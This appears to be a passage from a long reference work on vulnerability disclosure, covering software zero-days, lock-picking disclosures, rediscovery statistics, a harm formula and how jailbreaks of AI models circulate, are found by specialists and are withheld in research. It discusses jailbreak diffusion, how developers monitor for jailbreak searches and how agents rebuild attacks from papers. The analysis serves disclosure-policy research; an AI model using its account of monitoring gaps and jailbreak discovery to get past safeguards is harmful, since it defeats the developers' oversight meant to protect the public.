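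In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of Microsoft's security response team. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) summarises his account. Microsoft accused him of sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders, dismissed him in September 2024 and never told him what he was supposed to have shared. He sued in Cologne and won almost nothing. He described the releases as a protest against the dismissal and said "it was never about the bounties". Microsoft had not responded publicly when Burnel wrote. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) also names him as a former employee.

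In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave used the case to warn makers against making legal threats or breaking promises to researchers. The case only partly supports that warning. The legal threat came after the six releases, so it cannot have caused them. According to SecurityWeek, Naceri had complained in the spring that Microsoft ignored his messages and failed to pay for vulnerabilities he had reported, so the reporting process may have added to his anger. But his later account is mainly about losing his job, and a fairer bounty would probably not have resolved that grievance.

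By 8 September he had published ten Windows exploits, almost always within hours of Microsoft's monthly updates, when customers had the longest wait for the next one. In the same week he released exploits for products from three other companies (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). He released another Windows exploit in November (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*).

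Coordinated disclosure depends on finders wanting something that the maker can give them, such as credit, money or a safer product. Someone who wants to hurt the maker has no reason to accept an embargo. Treating finders well can reduce the number of such people, but makers also need to be able to fix a flaw quickly when they get no warning.

### AI-found flaws and the embargo

AI models can now find software flaws in large numbers. This is a reason to shorten embargoes, because other people may find the same flaw sooner, but also a reason to lengthen them, because maintainers have more flaws to repair. CPO Magazine reports that critics call the 90-day period outdated when models such as Anthropic's Mythos might find hundreds of flaws within minutes.

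The strain is greatest in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and the maintainers are often volunteers. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, told a mailing list for open-source security that these projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover the flaws found this way, and to stop handling them under embargo.

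Stanley also worried that undisclosed weaknesses could leak through the AI services maintainers were using to write fixes and advisories. The companies behind those services might train later models on what the maintainers typed in, and another user could then get the secret out of the model. Dahlman (2026), replying in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought this unlikely to matter much during an embargo. The security lists in question allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less time than a company needs to train a new model.

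Dahlman's main point was that some AI-found flaws are easier to find than others. If someone can find a flaw by running a small free model on a home computer, every attacker probably can too. Another flaw may have taken Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find, and few attackers would spend that much looking for it. A maintainer who knows how a flaw was found could therefore keep the more expensive kind secret for longer.

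He also argued that dropping embargoes would not relieve the maintainers, because each public flaw becomes an emergency that interrupts other repairs, and the number of flaws stays the same. He expected AI to speed up reporting more than fixing, because models had improved much faster at writing working code than at writing secure code.

Some open-source projects can still respond quickly. In the spring of 2026, the maintainers of FreeType, a widely used program for drawing fonts, fixed four flaws reported by Project Zero, each within four days. But a large number of reports can slow even a rich company. Project Zero sent Apple at least 14 reports about its image software on 25 August. By 3 November Apple had fixed four, with 20 days left before the deadline for the rest. A small group of volunteers that received 14 serious reports in one day would need more help or more time. But if AI has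 made the flaws easy to rediscover, keeping them secret for longer may not protect anyone.

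## The conditions under which publication lowers harm

Each of the three views depends on predictions about attackers and makers that may hold for some products but not others. Advocates of full disclosure predict that attackers already know about most weaknesses, or soon will, and that publicity leads makers to fix them much sooner. Advocates of trade secrecy predict that few attackers know, and that publication would teach many more of them long before anyone repaired the product. Advocates of coordinated disclosure predict that a maker given a private report and a deadline will repair the product about as fast as one facing bad publicity.

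*Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, a paper on open-source software, argues that under reasonable assumptions, anything that makes attacks easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. It covers access to a program's code rather than the announcement of a single flaw, but its approach is useful here. If these gains often cancel out, the interesting cases are those where one side gains more.

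### Swire's model

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, but the wartime slogan was that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when each is right.

He considers two effects of disclosure. It may help attackers by alerting them to a weakness they would have missed, and it may help defenders by showing them how to fix it or by alerting more of them. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases:

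| | Small help to defenders | Large help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Large help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy is best in the military case and publication in the open-source case. In the public domain, disclosure makes little difference. Information sharing is the difficult case, because defenders need to tell one another about a weakness without telling attackers. Blaze's master-key method is probably an information-sharing case, and AT&T at first circulated the details privately.

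*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the same argument, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why computers often differ from military bases. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it will walk round it next time and may tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore protects less the more often attacks happen, the more attackers learn from each one, and the more they share what they learn. The defender can recover some of the advantage by digging several pits or moving them between attacks. A hidden camera stays useful for longer, because trespassers can walk past it without learning that it is there.

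Attacks on software are easy to repeat. An attacker can send thousands of probes at a firewall, or buy many copies of a program and experiment on them. Swire also points out that a private warning about a flaw in Microsoft Outlook might have to reach millions of users, and some of them would leak it. He concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when a product has many outside users, when a warning can't be limited to the trustworthy ones, and when nobody can order them to install a defence.

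A hosted AI model fits this description only partly. Attackers can try prompts with little effort, learn from each refusal and share what works. But the developer can install a defence for every user at once, so its position is closer to a military chain of command than to the market for Outlook. It can also change its defences by retraining its classifiers, like a defender moving the pits. Its misuse monitoring resembles the hidden camera, since a user whose prompt succeeds may never learn that the conversation was flagged. A developer therefore has a better reason to keep its monitoring methods secret than to count on attackers missing the gaps in its classifiers.

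AI agents could also make attackers learn faster. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) modelled very large numbers of attackers that act independently or learn from their successes and failures. Lohn found that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential growth on the attacking side. This supports guarding an AI model in layers, though a developer still needs time to add a layer after a jailbreak appears.

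### Objections to the model

Swire asked for comments on his paper from the Full Disclosure mailing list, whose readers included people who broke into software for a living. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, called the paper "academic fluff" and said analogies with the physical world did not work at all. Swire had suggested that a program might protect itself by freezing when someone tampered with it. Aitel objected that researchers control the copy they are studying and can always restore it.

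Swire replied that this supported his argument, because it let attackers try as often as they liked. Aitel answered that Swire was confusing two meanings of "attack": studying a program on one's own machine, and breaking into somebody else's. He conceded that web applications were one of the few exceptions, since researchers have to study them on computers they do not control. Hosted AI models are now another exception. Their developers can watch for people searching for jailbreaks and close those people's accounts, whereas someone with a copy of an open-weight model can experiment unobserved for as long as they like.

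Aitel also complained, more seriously, that nobody could test the model, partly because Swire had not defined what made secrecy "effective". Swire rates his factors only as high or low. In *Swire on Disclosure*, an otherwise admiring review, Shostack doubted that defenders could estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will expect a secret to last for weeks when it may last for days. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make.

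Swire also compared the open-source community's assumption that attackers already know everything to the economic theory that share prices already reflect all available information. He doubted the assumption because programmers had told him that finding new vulnerabilities takes skill and hard work. Shostack replied that attackers only need to know enough to break in, and that outsiders can't see how well the underground market supplies them. Swire accepted that, if this was right, there was less reason for secrecy.

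Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire treated disclosure as all or nothing, when its supporters do not want to disclose everything. A finder can change which case in the table applies to a weakness by choosing how much to publish, for instance by giving a general warning about a jailbreak without the prompt.

Barry Fitzgerald, whose criticism Swire called "really thoughtful", thought that the two slogans conflicted less than the paper assumed. Supporters of free software demand openness about programs that people have received and may want to change. That demand did not extend to Trident missiles, because nobody on the mailing list owned one. Fitzgerald's point is about what owners are entitled to know, not whether telling them reduces harm. By his rule, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has a stronger claim to the details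 of its weaknesses than someone who only uses a hosted one.

### Why AI research may differ from software

By the end of the 2010s, AI researchers were arguing over whether to publish work that others could misuse, and they often borrowed their reasoning from the debate over software disclosure. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned them against assuming that that debate's conclusions applied to AI.

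They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another, and whether attackers have the skill to understand and apply it. Publication therefore mainly helps attackers who could use a method but would not otherwise have got it. The factors on the defenders' side are how many more people would look for a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

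These factors favour publication for many software flaws, because a patch usually exists and the maker can send it out cheaply. They are less favourable for master-keyed locks, where fixing the weakness means paying for new hardware. They are even less favourable for knowledge about nuclear weapons, because no adequate defence exists.

AI research can resemble any of these. For example, if a new method lets a computer imitate a familiar voice, criminals can use it to deceive people over the telephone, and no company can fix people's trust in familiar voices with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication may still help defenders more than attackers in some areas of AI, but that researchers have to show this for each area.

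Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is about research results, so it applies to jailbreaks only with some adjustment. The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak much as a software maker patches a flaw, but the victims of misuse are often people who have never used the model. A jailbreak for fraud and one for biological weapons could exploit the same gap in a classifier, and applying their factors would still lead to different conclusions about publishing each.

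Their list does not weight the factors, so it cannot settle a case in which they conflict. Better AI also changes several factors in opposite directions. It makes flaws easier to rediscover, which weakens the case for secrecy, but it speeds up attacks, which makes publication before a fix more dangerous.

For these reasons *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how AI companies should release models, proposes shifting part of the decision to the developer, which could give defenders early access to a new model. Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Such access helps defenders when they can use the model to repair their own products, but not when the weakness is in the model's own safeguards.

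### A simple test

The following illustrative calculation uses numbers invented for this reference to compare publishing a weakness today with keeping it private until it is fixed.

Let Tp be the time until the fix reaches users if the finder publishes, and Ts the time if the finder does not. Let q be the monthly harm attackers cause while the flaw is not public, as a share of the monthly harm they cause between publication and the fix. The value of q is zero if no attacker knows about the flaw, and one if every attacker who would use it already knows.

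The total harm with publication is the full monthly harm multiplied by Tp. Without publication, it is q times the monthly harm, multiplied by Ts. The monthly harm appears on both sides and cancels out, so publication lowers total harm when

Tp < q × Ts

or, equivalently, when q is greater than Tp divided by Ts.

| Case | Tp | Ts | Publication lowers harm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw that the maker ignores | 2 months | 24 months | q is above 1/12 |
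| Mechanical lock | 60 months | 120 months | q is above 1/2 |
| Hosted model, developer acts on private reports | 1 week | 2 weeks | q is above 1/2 |
| Open-weight model that nobody can fix | never | never | no value of q |

Suppose that publishing the software flaw would lead to 100 break-ins a month for two months, or 200 in all. If q is a quarter, secrecy would lead to 25 a month for two years, or 600 in all, so publication is much better. If q is one twentieth, secrecy would lead to only 120 and is the better choice, even though the maker does nothing for two years. Schneier's complaint about lazy makers therefore justifies publication only if some attackers already know about the flaw.

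The lock and the hosted model have the same threshold, but mistakenly publishing does far more harm with the lock. If q is one tenth, publishing the lock's weakness adds as much harm as 48 months of full publicity would cause, while publishing the hosted model's adds less than a week's worth.

The open-weight model will never be fixed, so publication can only raise the rate of harm, or leave it unchanged if every attacker already knows the weakness. Publication may still be worthwhile if companies that run the model respond by adding their own classifiers or choosing a different model.

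The same arithmetic can test coordinated disclosure. Suppose the finder of the software flaw gives the maker three months, and q is a quarter. If users have the fix by the deadline, there are 75 break-ins, compared with 200 after immediate publication. If the maker ignores the report, there are 275, because the finder still publishes the flaw. Telling the maker first is therefore the better policy if more than about 38% of such reports get a fix to users by the deadline. Google's figure of over 95% is far above this, but it counts fixes released rather than installed, and those makers knew that Google would publish.

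### What the formula leaves out

Because the monthly harm cancels out, a flaw that exposes holiday photographs can have the same threshold as one that shuts down a hospital. The finder still needs to know how severe the flaw is, because the estimate of q is always uncertain and a wrong estimate does more harm when the flaw is dangerous.

The formula leaves out the precautions users can take themselves, which strengthen the case for publication. For example, if people who read about a weak lock could prevent half of the resulting harm by adding a bolt, the threshold for the lock would fall from one half to one quarter. The formula also leaves out scientific gains, such as better defences in later products.

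It also assumes that harm stops when the fix arrives. An attacker who obtained instructions for a weapon the day before still has them. Publication is likely to cause a rush of attempts in the first few days, so a quick repair may prevent much less harm than a Tp of one week suggests.

Both q and the monthly harm also depend on how much the finder discloses. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on fully disclosed software flaws spread faster and further than attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Maple and colleagues would therefore ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, skill or money needed to exploit it. They would also consider how severe the weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, whether attackers can use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it.

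Finally, the option that causes the least total harm may not suit the maker. Swire (2006) argues in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that companies consider their competitive position as well as security when they decide what to disclose, and so may disclose much less than would be best for everyone. A finder therefore can't treat a maker's request for silence as evidence that silence is safer.

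Whether to publish a particular weakness then depends on four questions:

1. How many attackers already know about it, or would soon find it themselves?
2. Would publication bring a fix to users sooner, and by how much?
3. How much damage could someone do with it that they could not do otherwise?
4. Will the maker act on a private report?

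## What attackers already know and what published detail adds

Hobbs and Dodd wrote in 1853 that rogues already knew how to pick locks, but neither they nor their critics had any figures. Researchers have since surveyed burglars and their victims, and counted how often two people find the same software flaw. There is also some early evidence about who uses jailbreaks.

### How burglars get in

Most burglars do not pick locks. *Burglary of domestic dwellings* (Budd, 1999) examined how burglars entered homes, using the 1998 British Crime Survey, which asked 14,947 adults in England and Wales about crimes they had suffered. In 37% of successful burglaries they forced a lock on a door or window, in 24% they broke or removed a pane or door panel, and in 22% they came through an unlocked door or an open window. They had a key in only 6%. *Burglary Statistics UK* (Yurday, 2026) gives similar figures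 from a later survey, with a forced lock in over a quarter of incidents and an unlocked door in about one in five.

The 1998 survey had no separate category for picking. Victims who realised their lock had been picked would probably have chosen "other", which covered 6% of successful burglaries. But a skilled picker leaves little trace, and someone who comes home to an undamaged door may conclude that a family member forgot to lock it.

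*Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective* (Blevins, Kuhns and Lee, 2012) surveyed 422 randomly selected burglars in prison in North Carolina, Kentucky and Ohio. Only about one in eight reported picking locks or using a key they had acquired earlier, so the share who picked locks was probably smaller. They most often carried a screwdriver, followed by a crowbar and a hammer. About 41% said they usually acted on the spur of the moment, and only 12% said they typically planned.

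This survey misses burglars who were never caught, and they may be more skilful. An alarm industry foundation paid for the survey, according to UNC Charlotte's *Through the eyes of a burglar*. The industry had an obvious interest in the answers about alarms, but much less in those about lock picking.

These figures do not fit either side of the 1853 argument well. Most burglars seem not to study locks as keenly as Hobbs and Dodd described, and they don't need to when they can get in with a screwdriver or through an open window. Explaining how to pick a good lock therefore probably teaches burglars little they would use. It also gives most householders little protection, because burglars are not picking their locks.

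A published method matters more when it is easier than force. After Brocious released code for opening Onity locks, for example, a thief with a ready-made tool could open a hotel room door quietly and without skill, and the thefts from Texas hotel rooms followed. Quiet methods may also become more attractive as doors get stronger. Budd found that during the 1990s the share of successful burglaries involving a forced lock fell from 44% to 37%, while the share of failed attempts involving one rose from 61% to 68%. Budd's explanation is that forcing a lock had become less effective.

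### Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone

Software researchers have better records than criminologists, because software makers log flaws and often credit whoever reported them. In 2004, Rescorla used such records in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* to question whether people should spend so much effort looking for flaws.

He imagines a well-meaning researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If the researcher tells the maker, the maker announces a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into computers that don't have the fix yet. Cpub is the cost of those break-ins.

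If the researcher says nothing, there may never be any break-ins. But there is a probability, p, that an attacker will find the same flaw. The attacker then exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost of Cpriv, until somebody notices. The maker announces a fix, and the public attacks follow anyway. Telling the maker therefore lowers the expected cost only if

p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p would have to be above 80% before the researcher should report the flaw. This argument counts the damage that follows the announcement of a fix, so it weighs against coordinated disclosure as well as full disclosure.

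Rescorla could not measure p directly, so he looked at whether people find fewer flaws in a program as it ages. If they do, they are probably using up a limited stock, and two people searching the same program will often find the same flaw. If the rate stays constant, the stock is so large that two people will rarely find the same one.

He took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government index and grouped them by the year in which they first appeared in a program. Of the four years he tested, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. He also looked at four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no significant trend in any of them. Pooling all the data exaggerates the decline, but even then people took at least two and a half years to find half of the flaws. The curve he fitted to the pooled data implies that someone else would find a given flaw within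 three months in about 6% of cases, and within a year in about 22%.

On that curve somebody finds every flaw eventually, so silence only postpones the damage. Rescorla valued the delay by discounting later damage by between 3% and 12% a year, as economists do with future costs. Even at 3%, silence is better unless discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher. He thought so large a difference unlikely, because secret attacks tend to be noticed, and owners install fixes so slowly that most of the damage happens after that.

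Rescorla admitted that his data were in bad shape, and he did not claim to have proved that looking for flaws is useless. For one thing, he could not measure how much effort people put into the search. If more people search a program every year, they may keep finding flaws at a steady rate even as fewer remain.

He also assumed that people find flaws in a random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were closely related to those others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

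### Whether the stock of flaws runs down

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* repeated the test with better data from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. The government index often omitted older versions of a program that had the same flaw. Ozment and Schechter instead used OpenBSD's complete record of changes to date each flaw from the code itself.

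Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, including 87 that were there before the study began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. According to the best-fitting statistical model, people had found about two thirds of them by the end. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became less vulnerable with age.

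So at least some programs have a limited stock of flaws, and Rescorla's extreme case, in which p is close to zero, does not hold for them. But the stock shrank slowly. Half of the older flaws reported in OpenBSD took more than 2.6 years to find, even though its developers were looking for them. Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either, so some of the decline may have come from people losing interest in the old code. Their study is also only indirect evidence about whether two people will find the same flaw, because it looked at how fast the stock shrinks.

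### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2005 Ozment tried to count rediscoveries directly and found that Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the vulnerabilities.

RAND, a US research organisation, obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit before the software's maker knows about them. It then checked how many had since become public. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that a quarter became public within a year and a half, while almost 40% were still unknown to the public. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the "collision rate" as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given time. For RAND's collection, it was 5.76% over a year and less than 1% over 90 days.

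*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a higher figure in the same year. It examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when a second party independently reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws.

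Herr and colleagues' first version, published that July, had put the figures for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher. They later checked Chrome's records by hand and removed some "duplicates" that were repeated reports from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla | Any discovery, estimated from a fitted curve | About 22% within a year, probably too high |
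| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with more than one credited finder | Just under 8% |
| RAND | Flaws in a private collection that became public | 5.76% within a year |
| Herr and colleagues | A second report before the flaw became public | 12.7% |

The estimates differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. People who collect zero-days to use them want flaws that others will miss. Bug bounty hunters have no reason to avoid obvious flaws, and many of them use the same automated tools. RAND therefore probably studied flaws that were unusually hard to find, and Herr and colleagues studied many that were easier to find.

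The two studies also counted rediscoveries over different periods. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only until a flaw became public, because after that people have little reason to report it. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. RAND could follow a flaw for years, but it noticed a rediscovery only if somebody made the flaw public.

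None of these studies counts attackers who find a flaw and keep it to themselves. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures and adds that the collection behind them was small and perhaps unusual. Herr and colleagues mention one case in which somebody else had already secretly found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in a leaked set of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. They warn against treating this as a 20% rate, since nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

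A finder with no other information should therefore assume that a second person will probably not find the flaw during a three-month embargo. That favours telling the maker first over publishing at once. But the average is a poor guide to any particular flaw. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it independently within a few days. A finder who used a common tool or followed up a newly popular type of attack should expect someone else to find the flaw much sooner. Dahlman makes a modern version of this argument about flaws that a small AI model can find on a home computer.

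### From a few attackers to many

Even if one attacker already knows about a flaw, publication can make matters much worse by telling other attackers. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security company Symantec, measured this in 2012 with records of the files on 11 million computers. They searched the records for malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities and checked whether any had appeared before the vulnerability became public.

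"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited that early. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides can use this result. Advocates of openness can point out that attackers had almost a year before their victims knew there was anything to repair. Advocates of secrecy can reply that the early attackers were few and that disclosure brought in many more. The claim that rogues already know was true of some rogues in all 18 cases, but it was no guide to how many attacks would follow.

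Counting attacks may understate the harm before disclosure. Rescorla notes that an attacker with a secret method has reason to save it for valuable targets. The many attackers who learn it after disclosure attack whatever is still unrepaired. The study could also count only attacks that used files Symantec later recognised as malicious, so it probably missed some of the most careful attackers.

How soon large numbers of attackers exploit a flaw depends on what its finder publishes. Rescorla cites an earlier finding by Browne and colleagues that break-ins stay fairly rare while attackers have only a description of a vulnerability, then rise sharply once somebody releases a tool for exploiting it. This is the best evidence for the common compromise of describing a flaw but withholding the exploit. The finding dates from a time when a skilled person needed days or weeks to turn a description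 into an exploit.

That delay has shrunk. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, calculated that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Most of that drop happened before AI models could write exploits well. Now that they can, an attacker may need little more than the maker's update and a capable model, so withholding the exploit delays fewer people, and for less time. Users who take a month to install a fix are then exposed for most of that month, whether or not the finder publishes code.

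### Jailbreaks in circulation

In ChatGPT's first year, anyone who could search the web could find a jailbreak that worked on it. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in online forums, chat groups and websites that gather prompts. The five most effective worked about 95% of the time on the versions of ChatGPT then in use, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

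Old jailbreak prompts work less well now, and current models often refuse them. In tests by Maple and colleagues, techniques already in circulation raised the share of unsafe answers by only about eight percentage points.

People who understand the techniques do much better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The other two models resisted these attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a more recent universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

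If a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, the figure to look at is how soon an attacker could find any jailbreak that works as well as a given one, not the rediscovery rate that software researchers measure. Two people may both get in without ever finding the same jailbreak. An attacker rarely cares which flaw he uses, which weakens Rescorla's reasoning that a nearly endless stock of flaws makes a finder's silence safe because no attacker is likely to find that particular flaw. If the model is weakly defended, a competent attacker may need very little time to find an equally effective jailbreak.

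Criminals and armed groups also reportedly use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite accounts that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members in jailbreaking so that they can repair weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have reportedly used jailbreaks in their attacks.

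These accounts show that some dangerous people know what a jailbreak is and think it worth learning. They don't show how often the jailbreaks worked, or whether the model gave these people anything they could not have found elsewhere. Boko Haram has to train people, so some of its members may know how to jailbreak a model while most do not. A prompt that anyone can copy would make that training unnecessary.

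### Experts and copyists

Specialists now find new jailbreaks quickly. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the institute also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. It first worked only for a single question and answer, but within days the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

As recently as January, attackers had failed to find a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's own test. CNAS attributes much of the change since then to an attack method that the institute developed in February, but the tests involved different models and attackers, so they don't measure a trend by themselves. A finder who thinks others would need months to find a jailbreak may therefore be wrong as soon as somebody invents a better method.

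Publication probably adds almost nothing for experts, who can find an equivalent jailbreak in an afternoon. Some advocates of openness would conclude the same about attackers in general, but the institute's specialists break safeguards for a living, and their speed is a poor guide to how long a teenager, a fraudster or a recruit in an armed group would need. CNAS proposes that officials judge a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The scale runs from a single sophisticated team, through moderately capable groups that share methods, to anyone who can copy a posted prompt.

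Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 malicious people could find a certain jailbreak themselves, and 5,000 people, including those 20, would misuse it if it were posted. Those 20 are only 0.4% of the possible attackers, but if each could do 100 times as much damage as each of the others, they would account for about 29% of the total harm. Both figures are below the threshold of one half calculated in the previous section for a hosted model whose developer acts on private reports, so the finder should report the jailbreak privately.

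The answer changes if only experts can use the model's output. A jailbreak that yields advanced laboratory advice may be useless to nearly all of the other 4,980, in which case the people who could use it may already have it. If a jailbreak makes the model carry out a whole cyberattack, someone who copies it needs no expertise. Publication is most dangerous when a jailbreak is hard to find and its output is easy to use.

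This distinction also explains why Litchfield had reason to worry even if his code saved Slammer's author only 20 minutes. That author was clearly competent, and the estimate doesn't account for people who could not have written the code even with much more time.

### What withholding detail achieves

People who study jailbreaks now tend to publish less detail than Zou and colleagues did in 2023. JailbreakBench still asks for full prompts, but *ADVERSA*, Maple and colleagues, and the MATS researcher all withhold them, and *Unvalidated Trust* keeps its full transcripts in a restricted set.

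Leaving out the exact prompt stops people who can only copy. It does little to stop a specialist, and it may not delay a patient amateur for long if the method is fully described. Its main drawback is that it hinders other researchers.

Tiered access reduces that drawback, because selected reviewers and the affected companies can see everything. But material leaks as more people receive it, as Blaze's master-key paper did. Tiered access also gives somebody the power to decide who counts as a trusted researcher, and an independent jailbreaker such as Pliny might not qualify.

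AI has weakened the option of restricting only the code more than any other, because AI agents can now rebuild attacks from published papers. A paper that explains its method in full but withholds the program still gives an attacker with a capable agent much of what the program would have provided. Researchers who want to keep an attack from unskilled users can no longer rely on the difficulty of programming it, so they have to decide how much of the method to publish.

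The attacker still faces some obstacles. If the agent refuses to help, the attacker must first jailbreak it or switch to an open-weight model without such safeguards. The attacker must also test the rebuilt attack against the real target, which on a hosted model means sending many suspicious requests to a company that monitors for them. Withholding the method makes the attacker do more of this testing, which costs money and gives the developer more chances to notice.

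So withholding detail mainly delays less skilled attackers, and the delay is useful only if somebody repairs the weakness before it ends. A few weeks may be enough for a hosted model whose developer has the full report. With an open-weight model, the delay protects people only until someone else posts an equivalent prompt. In either case, researchers can immediately disclose that a model failed on a certain kind of request, because less skilled attackers can do very little with that information and experts probably assumed it already.

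## Whether disclosure gets weaknesses fixed

Advocates of full disclosure expect publicity to force a repair. After 1851, lockmakers fixed the weaknesses that somebody had exploited in front of witnesses, but few others. In two cases from the 2000s, people learned from the internet how to open common locks in seconds. One maker replaced its customers' locks within weeks, but most locks with the other weakness stayed on their doors.

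### Kryptonite's exchange of 2004

Kryptonite led the American market for bicycle locks. Many of its U-shaped locks had a tubular cylinder, which takes a round key. In mid-September 2004 a cyclist posted a video on bikeforums.net that showed someone opening one of these locks with the barrel of a cheap ballpoint pen. BikeBiz's *What does Kryptonite Corp think about blogging* reports that within a week people had read the discussion 340,000 times and half a million had downloaded the videos.

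Kryptonite improved its offer several times within a week. On 16 September it promised an upgrade for two of its product lines. A day later it was offering free upgrades for certain locks bought since September 2002, according to CNN/Money's *Kryptonite scrambles to find solution* (2004). CNN/Money's *Kryptonite offers rebates on locks* (2004) reports that by 20 September it had added a rebate for older locks. On 22 September it dropped these conditions and offered to exchange any of its tubular locks for free.

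The general manager, Steve Down, told the Boston Globe that sorting customers by model and date of purchase would have been too confusing. *Interview with Kryptonite's General Manager from The Boston Globe* (Kerber, 2005) puts the cost at $10 million. Kryptonite's parent company, Ingersoll-Rand, had annual sales of about $10 billion and could afford this. A manager at Planet Bike, a much smaller firm that also sold tubular locks, told Reuters that a recall could be "devastating".

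Kryptonite had other reasons to hurry. Freedom to Tinker's *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004) points out that the company promised up to $3,500 to anyone whose bicycle was stolen despite its lock. Lawyers also filed class actions within days. Kryptonite settled one of them by agreeing to stop making tubular locks, which it had already begun to do.

The British journalist John Stuart Clark had already described the pen trick in 1992, in a magazine article he worked on with a Nottingham bicycle thief. Other cycling magazines and a BBC consumer programme took up the story. Kryptonite went on selling tubular locks for another twelve years, and Down said that its managers had never heard of the article because the company had changed hands since. The article had not named Kryptonite and appeared in Britain, where the company was not the market leader, whereas the 2004 video showed a Kryptonite lock to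 the company's own customers.

BikeBiz asked Down whether a video sent privately to the company would have had the same effect. He said Kryptonite was about to launch locks with a different cylinder anyway, and would have brought them out as soon as possible. But he conceded that the forum post "made us do things quicker". A private report might therefore have led Kryptonite to sell better locks sooner. He gave no indication that it would have led to free replacements for people who already owned the old ones.

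Other makers of tubular locks did less, or acted later. Down complained that most competitors had "ducked down and got clean away". Master Lock first announced that its best locks were immune, without drawing attention to the tubular ones it also sold. It began a recall about nine days after Kryptonite's full offer. Kensington, which makes laptop locks, also offered free exchanges, according to ASIS International's *Lock Problems* (2005).

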